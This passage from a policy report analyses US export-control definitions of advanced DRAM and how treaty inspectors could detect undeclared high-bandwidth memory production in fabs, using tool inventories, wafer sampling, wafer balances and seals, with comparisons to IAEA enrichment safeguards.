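Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security described two loopholes in this definition in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A fab could fit more memory into the same area without reducing the half-pitch, either by using a more compact cell or by stacking dies. For example, a cell with an area of 4*F*² measures 0.0016 µm² at 20 nanometres, so it would be smaller than the conventional 18-nanometre cell but outside the definition. The bureau also acknowledged that the half-pitch rule had not captured HBM.

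The December 2024 rule replaced the half-pitch with two measurements. DRAM counted as advanced if its cells were smaller than 0.0019 µm² or its density was above 0.288 Gb/mm². Both numbers came from an industry forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which gives them for an 18-nanometre half-pitch. The bureau said it intended the change to prevent future workarounds, especially the production of HBM, and not to alter which fabs the controls affected.

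Six weeks later it changed the numbers again. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the definition covers DRAM that has any one of the following:

- a cell area of less than 0.0026 µm²
- a density above 0.20 Gb/mm²
- more than 3,000 TSVs per die

The bureau explained that the roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model and did not match the DRAM that fabs were making at 18 nanometres. It said the new numbers reflected its original intent, but acknowledged that they brought additional DRAM fabs under the controls.

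The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, objected that the new limits corresponded to a half-pitch of 20.8 nanometres. The arithmetic is right, since 6 × 0.0208² is 0.0026. The disagreement is about whether "18 nanometres" refers to the roadmap's formula or to products the industry puts in that class. An inspection regime can avoid this dispute by specifying the measured cell area instead of the process name.

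The three-part definition appears to be still in force. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes the January 2025 rule as remaining in effect. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended one of the rule's deadlines for chip designers, which suggests it had not abandoned the rule. The latest major change is the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It amends the part of the regulations that contains the DRAM definition, but neither the bureau's summary nor the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a change to the definition.

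### Why the definition does not separate HBM from DDR5

SK hynix's HBM3 die has a density of 0.16 Gb/mm², which is below both the old and new density limits. The DDR4 die, at 0.296 Gb/mm², is above both. The density limit would therefore misclassify both products if it were used as a test for HBM.

Newer HBM dies may fall on either side of the 0.20 Gb/mm² limit, depending on the maker. HBM3E and the first HBM4 stacks use 24-gigabit dies, which exceed the limit only if they are smaller than 120 mm². They would cover 150 mm² at the HBM3 density, but newer processes have smaller cells, which could bring some makers' dies below 120 mm². Commodity dies should be well above the limit. The US-China Business Council puts the most advanced DRAM at a half-pitch of 14 nanometres. Scaling the roadmap's density from 18 nanometres gives 0.288 × (18/14)², or about 0.48 Gb/mm². That is probably a little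 high for real DDR5, because the bureau found the roadmap too optimistic about density.

The cell-area limit covers both the HBM3 die and the DDR4 die. If the DDR4 die's cells were 0.0026 µm² or larger, they would have to fill at least 83% of the die to reach its density, which is implausible because the peripheral circuits need much more than the remaining space. The DDR4 cells must therefore be smaller than the limit, and the HBM3 cells are similar. The limit would also cover practically any other commodity DRAM from a modern fab, so inspectors who measured the cells would learn that the fab could make competitive HBM dies, but not whether it was doing so.

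Only the TSV limit distinguishes between the products. In its slides, the Bureau of Industry and Security links the December limits to fabs that could at best make HBM3, and the January limits to fabs that could at best make HBM2. It says it needed "one more parameter" to separate HBM2 production from other uses. But DRAM has to meet only one of the three criteria, so the TSV limit can only widen the definition. It adds dies with many vias and large cells, and it does not exempt a DDR5 die that has no vias.

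The US-China Business Council, whose members have a commercial interest in looser controls, asked the bureau to drop the cell-area and density limits and keep only the TSV count. This would weaken export controls, because a fab could buy equipment for making ordinary DRAM, stay outside the definition, and add TSV tools later. A treaty would have to prevent the same diversion. But the council's version is the better test for inspectors who already have access to a declared fab and need to find out what it is making now.

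As a compromise, the council also proposed a licence exception for older DRAM once the bureau receives confirmation that the equipment will not be used for HBM. It did not explain how anyone would confirm this. A fab owner's promise would not be enough under a treaty, so inspectors would still need a way to check the product.

### 3DS memory and the number of vias

3DS server memory is the hardest product for a TSV test because its DDR dies also have TSVs. If inspectors treated any TSV as evidence of HBM, they would accuse every legitimate 3DS producer of making it.

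Counting vias avoids this problem, at least for DDR4. Samsung announced in 2016 that an HBM2 die had more than 36 times as many through-silicon vias as an 8-gigabit DDR4 die built for stacking. This implies about 140 vias in the DDR4 die, so the US limit of 3,000 is more than 20 times higher. HBM has stayed above the limit. Samsung reported over 5,600 vias per die in 2020 for HBM2E, the next version.

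The gap comes from the width of the connection. The vias in HBM3E carry 1,024 data lines up through the stack, along with commands and power, and HBM4 doubles the data lines to 2,048. A 3DS stack usually has only four or eight data lines to the outside. DDR5 fetches 16 bits at a time for each line, so even if every bit had its own via, the stack would need only 64 or 128 vias for data.

Stacked DDR5 may need more power connections than DDR4 did, and Samsung's figure is ten years old, so inspectors should count the vias in a few current 3DS dies before relying on the limit. But the via count would have to rise about twentyfold to cause a false alarm, and nothing in the way DDR5 works suggests such an increase.

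A bigger concern is memory designed to stay below the limit. A die with half as many data lines as HBM3E might need fewer than 3,000 vias and still be useful beside an accelerator. A treaty could lower the limit to 1,000 vias, which is still about seven times the count for stacked DDR4 and would leave much less room for this kind of design.

The table applies the January 2025 criteria to each product, assuming a recent DRAM process and, for HBM3, at least as many vias as in HBM2.

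| Product | Cell area below 0.0026 µm² | Density above 0.20 Gb/mm² | More than 3,000 TSVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity DDR die | Yes | Yes: 0.296 for SK hynix's DDR4 | No: none |
| DDR die for 3DS memory | Yes | Probably | No: about 140 in Samsung's DDR4 |
| HBM3 die, except the top one | Yes | No: 0.16 | Yes |
| Top die of an HBM3 stack | Yes | No: about 0.16 | No: none |
| Finished 8-high HBM3 stack | Yes | Yes: up to 1.28 | Yes |

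The top die looks like commodity memory if inspectors only count vias. If the fab used an older process with cells larger than 0.0026 µm², the top die would meet none of the criteria. Inspectors would have to recognise it from its banks and data connections.

The result for the finished stack follows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of a stack's density, which is total capacity divided by footprint. Eight dies of 0.16 Gb/mm² therefore reach up to 1.28 Gb/mm². In December the bureau had set the limit in gigabits but described the measurement in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. Measured in gigabytes, the same stack has a density of 0.16 GB/mm², which would have put it below the limit. The January rule corrected this mismatch.

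### Other stacked memories

The definition could also miss HBM because of what counts as a TSV. In its slides, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a TSV as a connection that "passes completely through a silicon wafer or die". This description includes both filled and unfilled vias but does not mention blind vias, which stop partway through. The vias in an HBM wafer are blind until the wafer is thinned, so on a literal reading, a wafer with 5,000 copper-filled vias per die could leave the DRAM fab with no TSVs. A treaty would need to count blind vias too.

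Some newer designs, such as Saimemory's nine-layer memory, add the vias even later and only reserve space for them in each layer. Inspectors who sampled one of these wafers before the vias were added would count none, but they could see the reserved space. The treaty could therefore also cover dies with space reserved for more than a set number of vias.

A simpler test works for finished stacks, however the maker connected the dies. The December 2024 rule introduced a separate control on HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security divides a stack's bandwidth by its area and controls any stack above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that it said all HBM then in production exceeded. The control applies even if the memory does not follow the official HBM standard, so a country could not avoid it by changing the design slightly and renaming the product. Dividing by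 area also stops a maker from avoiding the control by using several smaller stacks.

This test separates HBM from 3DS memory by a wide margin. An HBM3 stack with 1,024 data lines, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second and would score 6.8 even if it covered 120 mm². A DDR5 die with 16 lines at the same speed has a bandwidth of 12.8 gigabytes per second and would score about 0.24 if it covered 54 mm². Stacking DDR5 dies in a 3DS package adds capacity but no data lines, so it does not raise the score. However, inspectors can only apply the test after stacking, when diversion is nearly complete.

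### When the difference becomes visible

An inspector cannot tell from a blank wafer which product it will become. The first patterned layers show the spacing of the dies, and the layout of the banks becomes clear as the fab builds the transistors. An inspector who knows what the declared DDR5 design looks like could then notice that a wafer does not match it. The capacitors that follow add little information because they are similar in DDR5 and high-bandwidth memory.

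The deep etch of the vias provides much stronger evidence because it leaves thousands of holes in each die that are large enough to count under an optical microscope, whereas measuring a DRAM cell requires an electron microscope. But by then most of the work on the wafer's memory cells is done. Later, the wide data connections become visible in the wiring, and thinning exposes the vias on the back.

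Comparing layouts gives the earliest warning and also works for top dies and for designs that add the vias last. But it requires the owner to give inspectors a reference image or design file for every declared product, which owners may resist because details such as the via layout are proprietary. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a similar problem with processors, finding that contracts could prevent chipmakers from examining their customers' design files and that a chip's performance was hard to judge from a file anyway. It therefore preferred properties that a chipmaker can verify directly, such as the process used and the number of transistors. Inspectors of memory could similarly check the die size and the numbers of banks and vias against declared values, and ask for the full layout only if they did not match.

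A single sampled wafer can prove that a fab has made HBM dies. If the fab has declared only commodity DRAM, its owner would find it very hard to give an innocent explanation for a wafer with an HBM layout and thousands of vias per die. The owner could say it was an experiment, but would still have to explain the undeclared HBM mask set. A wafer of ordinary DDR5 is much weaker evidence that the fab isn't making HBM, because the next lot could be HBM.

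In a mixed fab, where some HBM is legal, identifying a die as HBM is of little use because it doesn't show whether the die was declared. Undeclared HBM dies could come from the same masks as the declared ones and be physically identical to them, so inspectors would have to count the wafers.

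## What inspectors could see inside a memory fab

Inspectors could tell HBM dies from commodity dies only if the fab's owner let them close enough to see the differences. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of such inspections in a memory fab. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the technologies for monitoring AI data centres do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested, and they call for pilot programmes. Fab inspections seem no further along, so estimates of what they would catch are inferred from how fabs work.

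### Outside the fence

Satellite images and electricity data can show that an owner is building a new hall or has shut a fab down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes using both to check shutdowns, and Scher and Thiergart think satellites could already detect the construction of new fabs. But neither source would reveal much about which type of memory a running fab makes. If each of HBM's 19 or so extra steps used as much energy as an ordinary step, converting a whole fab would raise its electricity use by less than 3%, and converting a tenth of it would add less than 0.3%. Ordinary changes in output would hide an increase of that size.

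Outside evidence is most useful when a fab doesn't have TSV machines yet, because inspectors could track orders, customs records and deliveries for them. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the chip supply chain like this, though they doubt that its raw materials are specific enough to AI. The machines are more specific, but even deep-silicon etchers have an innocent use in making 3DS memory.

It can also be unclear where one fab ends and the next begins. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two buildings of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that share an automated overhead track for wafers. US export rules treated them as separate fabs. One was on a restricted list, but the other could import advanced tools because it officially ran only older processes. An observer outside can see the bridge between the buildings but not what crosses it. A treaty would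 have to count such buildings as one fab. Otherwise a DRAM fab could send wafers to a TSV hall next door and still be listed as having no TSV equipment.

Equipped and mixed fabs already have the machines, so diversion there might produce no outside sign at all.

### Walking through the cleanroom

A visitor to a modern fab sees many machines but hardly any wafers, because the wafers travel in closed carriers, mostly on overhead tracks, and the machines process them behind panels. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2001) already set fully automated transport within and between bays as a goal. Inspectors walking through a fab would therefore have to infer the product from the equipment.

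In a DRAM fab not yet equipped for high-bandwidth memory, inspectors may be able to detect a switch just by looking at the tools. Temporary bonders, deep-silicon etchers and plating machines for large vias would be out of place there, and inspectors who knew the relevant models could recognise them in a single visit. The owner might say that one etcher was for research, but a row of them would be hard to explain that way. Empty floor space with new gas and power connections would be weaker evidence, because owners prepare space for all kinds of expansion.

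In an equipped fab, inspectors would expect to find these machines and would want to know whether they were running. A walk through the fab would show this only for the moment of the visit, and an owner with a few days' notice could pause the work. A running machine also may not be making product, because fabs regularly process non-product wafers to check that a machine works properly or to prepare it for production, as Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) explains. In a mixed fab, a walk adds very little because the owner is allowed to run every machine on the floor.

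Visiting at short notice would help inspectors. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections, which are visits prompted by a suspicion, but its Executive Council must approve them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either country could block a visit to its own fabs or delay it until the carriers were gone.

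### The tool inventory

A complete list of machines would give inspectors an upper limit on HBM output. Every HBM wafer except those for top dies has to pass through the TSV tools, and the slowest TSV step sets the limit. Suppose a mixed fab declares that it sends 20,000 wafers a month through these steps, but its machines could handle 30,000. Inspectors would then have to find out how the extra capacity was being used, if at all. It might be idle, since makers buy equipment ahead of demand and keep some in reserve for breakdowns.

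An unequipped fab should contain no TSV tools, which inspectors can easily check inside the building. Tools stored elsewhere are a harder problem. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala point out that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not. Patel, Xie and Bennett report that CXMT has stockpiled a large number of tools in case export controls tighten. An inventory would therefore have to include warehouses and the owner's other sites.

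Under a treaty that gave them regular access, inspectors could record each machine's serial number and look for the same machine at the next visit. They would still miss machines that the owner had never declared. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* concludes that regulators should assume they cannot control how a company uses equipment once it is in the country. That assumption is reasonable for export controls, which usually operate from a distance, but too pessimistic for a treaty with regular inspections.

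The toolmakers' records offer inspectors a partial check for undeclared TSV lines. Toolmakers' engineers install and service the machines, and SK hynix's dispute with Hanmi suggested how quickly HBM production could suffer without them. An undeclared line would probably need service visits and spare parts, and the supplier would have records of both. This check works less well when the supplier is in the same country as the fab and under the same government's control.

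### Masks, records and staff

An undeclared HBM mask set could alert inspectors before the fab started any HBM wafers. They could compare the masks in the fab's store with a list of declared products without studying the circuits. Lithography machines normally shrink the pattern fourfold, so a die 10 mm wide is 40 mm wide on the mask. The mask for the vias would be more revealing, because it would have thousands of openings for each die.

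A fab can have HBM masks without using them. An equipped fab that used to make HBM may have kept its old set, and another fab may have acquired a set to develop a future product. Inspectors could ask the owner to destroy the masks or put them under seal. In a mixed fab, declared and undeclared dies can come from the same masks, so how many times the fab uses each mask matters more than whether it has the mask.

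The fab's production software directs each lot from machine to machine and records the product name, the steps completed and the equipment used. An accurate record of an HBM lot would include the via steps, but the owner controls the software and chooses the names. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe how CXMT changed the name of a DRAM process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19, which put the name on the permitted side of the US limit. Inspectors should therefore compare product names with machine logs, mask use and chemical purchases. Falsifying all of these consistently would be much harder than renaming a product, though how much harder is unknown.

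Discrepancies are also common in honest fabs. Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014) lists skipped steps, duplicated steps and wrong recipes among the ordinary reasons fabs lose wafers. A wafer lot with a strange history may be an HBM lot, an experiment or a mistake, and inspectors would have to look at the wafers to find out.

Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Converting an unequipped fab would involve installers, process engineers and packaging staff, so many people would notice. In a mixed fab, an engineer could work on undeclared HBM every day without knowing that the owner had declared a smaller amount.

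### Sampling wafers

Examining wafers gives inspectors the strongest evidence in a fab that has declared no HBM. They can also tell HBM from 3DS memory by counting the vias, so the method works even if the fab has a legitimate use for its TSV tools. The remaining question is how many wafers they need to examine.

Suppose a share *f* of the lots in the fab is HBM, and inspectors choose *n* lots at random. Each choice misses HBM with a probability of 1 − *f*, so the chance of missing it every time is

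*P*(miss) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of detection, the chance of a miss has to be 5% or less. The table applies the formula to a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, or 4,000 lots of 25 wafers.

| Share of lots that are HBM | HBM wafers started per month | Lots needed for a 95% chance of detection | Share of a month's lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 1.5% |
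| 3% | 3,000 | 99 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 7.5% |

The formula slightly overstates the number of lots to check because inspectors would not choose the same lot twice. If 40 of 4,000 lots were HBM, checking about 290 would be enough. At ten minutes per check, 59 lots would take about ten hours and 299 would take about 50. Inspectors could also spread the checks over several visits. Once HBM lots reached a stage at which inspectors could recognise them, checking 100 lots a month would give a 63% chance of detection in the first month and 95% after three, if 1% of lots were HBM.

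These numbers depend on three assumptions, and an owner could undermine each of them.

Inspectors have to pick lots at random themselves from a complete list. If the list comes from the owner's software, they also need to check it against the carriers in the building, because an HBM lot missing from the list can never be picked.

Inspectors would need to see every lot they choose, coming back later for any they couldn't see the first time. Some lots will be inside a machine when inspectors ask for them, and certain steps take hours. But if inspectors excuse 5% of the lots for this reason, an owner who diverts 5% of lots to HBM could hide all of them among the excused ones.

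Inspectors who rely on counting vias can't recognise an HBM wafer until after the deep etch. Suppose a wafer spends the last quarter of its time in the fab after that etch. If 5% of all lots are HBM, only about 1.25% of all lots are then recognisable as HBM, and inspectors need to sample 239 lots instead of 59. Sampling only lots past that etch would bring the number back to about 59, but it would miss a recent diversion, and it would fail if the lots went to another building for their vias. Comparing layouts instead of counting vias would avoid both problems.

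Wafers for top dies would also pass a via count as ordinary DRAM, which raises the sample for 8-high stacks from 59 lots to 67. Lots may also be mixed. The 2001 roadmap called for fabs to be able to run a different recipe for each wafer in a carrier, so one HBM wafer could travel with 24 DDR5 wafers. If inspectors pick one wafer at random from each chosen lot, their chance of picking HBM is the same whether the owner concentrates the HBM wafers in a few lots or spreads them across many. If they examined every wafer in each chosen lot, spreading the HBM wafers out would make them easier to find. With 1% of wafers diverted and no more than one in any lot, a quarter of all lots would contain HBM, and examining 11 lots would be enough.

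Sampling is also useful in a fab without equipment for making vias, because the owner might make dies with an HBM layout there and add the vias elsewhere. Inspectors would find no holes to count, so they would need to compare layouts. If the vias are added elsewhere by the via-middle method, the wafers must leave the fab before their wiring is complete. Inspectors could check outgoing carriers for unfinished wafers, although companies may have honest reasons to send these to a sister fab or a laboratory.

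Inspectors need far larger samples in a mixed fab, where finding some HBM is expected and doesn't show that the owner's declaration is false. Suppose the owner declares that 30% of lots are HBM and the true share is 33%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with no more than a 5% risk of accusing an honest owner, inspectors would have to sample about 2,600 lots, or nearly 1,600 if all the samples came from a single month's 4,000 lots. In a fab with no declared HBM, they would need only 99 lots to have the same chance of detecting a 3% HBM share. For a mixed fab, it would be more practical to count every wafer that enters the TSV tools.

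### The wafer balance

Inspectors could also try to account for every wafer. If *S* wafers enter production in a month, *F* leave as finished product, *X* become scrap and the number of unfinished wafers in the fab rises by Δ*W*, then the number missing is

*M* = *S* − *F* − *X* − Δ*W*

An honest fab with perfect records would have *M* = 0. If scrap and yield are uncertain by 3% of wafer starts, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month could lose 3,000 a month without a clear discrepancy. The 3% is only an illustration, because memory makers do not readily share these figures.

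Random errors partly cancel out over longer periods. If the monthly errors were independent, the uncertainty over a year would be about 3,000 × √12, or 10,400 wafers, so a diversion of 3,000 a month, or 36,000 a year, would stand out. But if the owner overstated scrap by the same amount every month, all 36,000 could stay hidden.

Counting errors for product wafers are probably well below 3%. Semiconductor Digest reports that fabs moved product wafers automatically and tracked many of them individually in 2008. The greater uncertainty is whether a wafer recorded as scrap was really scrapped. McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement* finds that yield figures depend heavily on the accuracy of data that operators enter, and that many companies' engineering and finance departments use different systems and disagree about the results. Such disagreements would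 look suspicious to an inspector, but they may be normal.

One remedy would be for the owner to keep scrapped wafers until inspectors had counted them and looked at a sample. If a fab scrapped 3,000 wafers a month, they would fill 120 carriers. Broken wafers would be harder to count, but inspectors could weigh the pieces.

Non-product wafers leave a larger gap. According to Semiconductor Digest, fabs used them in large quantities, moved them by hand and kept only minimal records. They were almost the same quality as production wafers. Fabs also reused them several times and sent some to outside companies for reclaiming, so wafers that were neither product nor scrap regularly left the building. Tracking may have improved since 2008, but a balance that begins with recorded production starts would still leave these wafers out. It should begin with deliveries of blank wafers and include the reclaiming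 companies.

A further check would compare the wafers with the amount of DDR5 the fab sells. If 3% of wafers became HBM, DDR5 output would fall by about 3%, but so would the output of an honest fab with slightly more defects. In the simplest model in Leachman's notes, the share of working dies is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of 0.54 cm², a rise from 0.20 to 0.26 defects per cm² lowers the yield from 89.8% to 86.9%, which cuts output by about 3%. DRAM makers repair some faulty dies with spare cells, so real yields would respond differently. Leachman also notes that defect densities vary widely from lot to lot. Inspectors would therefore struggle to detect a small diversion from sales figures, although a large one should be obvious.

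Even a perfect wafer balance would not reveal mislabelled wafers, because *M* stays zero if the owner ships HBM wafers as DDR5. The balance is therefore useful only when combined with sampling or a separate count at the TSV tools.

### Cameras, counters and seals

Permanent monitoring would cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras in data centres mainly to confirm that nobody removes, adds or alters chips. Monitoring a fab is harder because wafers are supposed to move, and a ceiling camera would see only closed carriers. Monitors would have to be where production of high-bandwidth memory differs from that of ordinary DRAM, above all at the entrances of the TSV etchers and plating machines.

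In a mixed fab, the most useful measure would probably be a reader at each TSV etcher that checks every wafer against the list of declared HBM. Production wafers already carry the identification marks this requires. Test wafers would raise the count and would need marks too, which an article in Semiconductor Digest recommended for the fabs' own benefit. Inspectors would also have to allow for top dies, which don't go through the etchers. They would still need the tool inventory, because the readers would not detect an etcher that the owner had installed in another building.

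Inspectors would need to do less at an equipped fab whose TSV tools are idle. They could put seals on the machines' loading doors or power connections and check them at each visit. A broken seal might mean that the owner had used the machine, or that someone had repaired a leak, so the owner should have to notify inspectors before any maintenance. Removing the machines would be safer than sealing them, because the fab would then be unequipped and the owner would need time to bring them back. If the fab makes 3DS memory, its TSV tools have to keep running, so inspectors would need readers at the machines and samples of the wafers processed there.

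If a fab doesn't yet have the machines needed to make high-bandwidth memory, inspectors have nothing to seal. Cameras at the loading docks could record new machines arriving, which might be enough to detect a switch if inspectors could also open the crates.

### What the owner would have to reveal

Most of these checks would expose information that memory makers guard closely. When the United States offered subsidies for new fabs under its CHIPS Act, it asked applicants for their projected capacity by wafer type, their utilisation rate and their expected wafer yield. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* reports that South Korean chipmakers saw this as a threat to their trade secrets. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea views the US Chips Act as a drag* (2023) quotes the South Korean trade ministry's warning that the conditions could violate companies' "management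 and technology rights". Treaty inspectors would want actual figures rather than forecasts, and some of them might come from a rival rather than an ally offering money.

Recipes are even more sensitive than yields. IEEE's *Factory Integration* (2023), a chapter of an industry roadmap, says fabs need to protect recipes and equipment settings from unauthorised viewing, including by toolmakers and other suppliers. Inspectors don't need the settings to tell HBM from DDR5. Most kinds of access have a less revealing alternative that still gives inspectors the information they need.

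| Access | What it would expose | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the fence | Expansion plans and, through electricity use, a rough idea of utilisation | Usually unnecessary |
| Walk through the cleanroom | Suppliers and the arrangement of machines | An agreed route, with screens and unrelated machines covered |
| Tool inventory | The capacity of each step and the fab's bottlenecks | A list of TSV tools only, with the right to search for others |
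| Mask sets | The complete circuit layout | Measurements of die size and the number of via openings |
| Production records | Recipes, yields and customers | Lot lists and machine histories without recipe settings |
| Sampled wafers | The via layout, cell structure and defects | A low-power microscope on site, with no images taken away |
| Cameras and counters | Output and breakdowns as they happen | Wafer counts instead of video |

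The less revealing versions leave more room for cheating. If the owner covers unrelated machines, for example, inspectors have to be sure that none of the covers hides an etcher. Inspection regimes for other industries have developed managed access for this problem, which lets the owner shield secrets but still requires an answer to the inspectors' question.

US law exempts trade secrets in CHIPS Act applications from freedom-of-information requests, according to NIST, the American standards agency, but that would not stop a foreign inspector from describing a via layout to engineers at home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft agreement forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from AI training sites, and a treaty could apply the same rule to fabs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each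 country could examine chip designs under strict information security.

The risk is also unequal because CXMT trails the leaders in HBM. A Chinese inspector could learn more from an SK hynix wafer than a Korean or American inspector could from a CXMT wafer. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would therefore have the strongest reasons to resist sampling, even though their mixed fabs would need the closest monitoring.

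## What inspections of other dual-use plants show

Uranium enrichment plants and chemical factories pose the same problem as memory fabs, because equipment that makes a permitted product can also make a forbidden one. International inspectors have worked in both industries for decades. For some foreign chip fabs, the United States has tried a lighter method, in which equipment suppliers report on their customers.

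### Checking the design of an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Centrifuges raise the share to about 5% for reactor fuel, and the same machines can raise it to the 90% or so that weapons designers want. Most of the effort goes into reaching 5%. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the plant starts from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes if it starts from 5% fuel.

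A DRAM fab is similarly close to making HBM, since it already carries out most of the steps. An enrichment plant can feed finished fuel back into its centrifuges, so a stockpile of fuel gives a country that cheats a head start. But a memory maker gets no such head start from stockpiled DDR5, because finished DDR5 wafers cannot become HBM.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors look for: removing declared uranium, making extra fuel from undeclared uranium, and enriching beyond the declared level. Making extra fuel resembles overproducing HBM in a mixed fab, and enriching beyond the declared level resembles switching an equipped fab from 3DS memory to HBM.

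A state has to submit a plant's design to the IAEA as soon as it decides to build, and inspectors may visit before the builders pour any concrete. They later walk through the plant with the drawings, looking for pipes or valves that the drawings omit. They also list the plant's essential equipment. The IAEA considers the plant capable of operating from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that the owner has removed or disabled it.

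A memory treaty could copy this rule almost unchanged. Its list would include deep-silicon etchers, plating machines for large vias and temporary bonders, and a fab that had them would count as able to make HBM, whatever it declared. This would close a gap in MIRI's draft agreement, which allows monitoring to end once a plant changes its purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also keeps checking converted plants. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) mentions two recent inspections of former weapons plants, in Russia and Iraq, under rules that apply ten years after conversion.

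### Visits, flows and samples

Inspectors verify an enrichment plant's whole inventory once a year. In between, they usually visit every month, or several times a year without warning. They can also make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, where they look for new valves, changed piping and undeclared places to withdraw uranium. An agreed route through the halls can let inspectors see the pipes while keeping secret centrifuge parts out of sight.

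The IAEA aims to have all the uranium that enters or leaves a plant available for checking, and to verify a random sample of at least 20% of it. In a fab that starts 4,000 lots a month, 20% would be 800 lots. If the fab had declared no HBM but ten of the lots were HBM, inspectors who compared the layouts of the sampled lots would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten. A sample of 800 lots is more demanding than the samples of 59 or 99 considered earlier, but it would still be too small to reveal slight overproduction in a mixed fab.

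Some operators also enter their records in an electronic "mailbox" before they know whether inspectors are coming. The IAEA finds that combining random visits with a mailbox can provide the same verification in fewer inspection days. A memory fab could easily do this because its software already tracks every lot. The owner would submit the lot list each day and could not change it after learning of a visit.

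Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental samples in centrifuge halls. Uranium particles settle on surfaces, and a laboratory can tell from them whether the plant has enriched beyond its declared level. Memory fabs have no equivalent test, because HBM and 3DS memory leave the same copper and silicon residues, and a swab of a plating machine would not show which one it had processed. Once the wafers have gone, inspectors have to rely on logs, readers and any dies the owner has kept.

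One advantage of wafers over uranium is that inspectors can count them. Uranium gas leaves hard-to-measure deposits in pipes, and operators rarely stop a plant to clean them out. The IAEA generally inspects plants that handle loose material more intensively than those that handle only sealed, countable items. A fab belongs in the second group, provided that inspectors also check what is printed on the wafers.

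### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for normal losses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more) and 75 kg in uranium below that level. Inspectors try to establish that the owner has not diverted this much, either all at once or in small amounts over an accounting period.

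They also consider the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for its pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to below 20%. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency sets target detection times for each category of material and uses them to decide how often to inspect.

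These estimates assume that the cheat has already built and tested everything else it needs. Memory inspectors should assume the same. An owner could order masks and train staff long before starting the first HBM lot, so visits should be frequent enough that at least one falls between the first step inspectors could detect and the first finished stacks. That period may be much shorter than the full switch time.

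The quantity goal is harder to copy. The 25 kg figure comes from the physics of a bomb and does not change when centrifuges improve. HBM has no comparable physical threshold, so negotiators would have to choose a number, such as the memory for 10,000 H100-class accelerators. At 80 gigabytes each, that is 800,000 gigabytes, or 400,000 working dies of 16 gigabits. The same memory would take only about 267,000 dies of 24 gigabits, so a limit expressed in dies would allow more memory as dies became denser. A limit in gigabytes would avoid this but would not account for faster memory. Negotiators would have to revise the threshold regularly, along with the via count and other features that identify HBM.

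Time estimates can become outdated even for uranium. The IAEA warns that some plants could make a significant quantity faster than it used to assume. Goldston and colleagues model a large plant, able to fuel about 30 big reactors, with eight units of 10,000 centrifuges each. If the operator re-piped one unit and fed it fuel from the other seven, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month, counting ten days' worth of stored fuel. They present this as a rough guide that excludes re-piping time. Even so, an operator who finished the pipework soon after a monthly visit could have material for several bombs before the next visit.

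They therefore recommend instruments that work without an inspector present. One kind, which the IAEA was beginning to deploy in 2016, clamps onto a pipe and measures the enrichment of the gas inside. Others would weigh the cylinders that feed the centrifuges and collect the product. Together, these instruments would show that the re-piped unit had stopped its normal flow, but the operator could tell the IAEA that the unit was down for maintenance. The same excuse would work for a sealed etcher in a memory fab, so inspectors would need the right to visit unannounced during declared maintenance.

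Goldston and colleagues also insist on an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose the readers at a mixed fab's TSV tools scan 20,000 HBM wafers a month and wrongly flag one in 1,000. Inspectors would then get 20 false alarms a month and might soon stop taking any alarm seriously.

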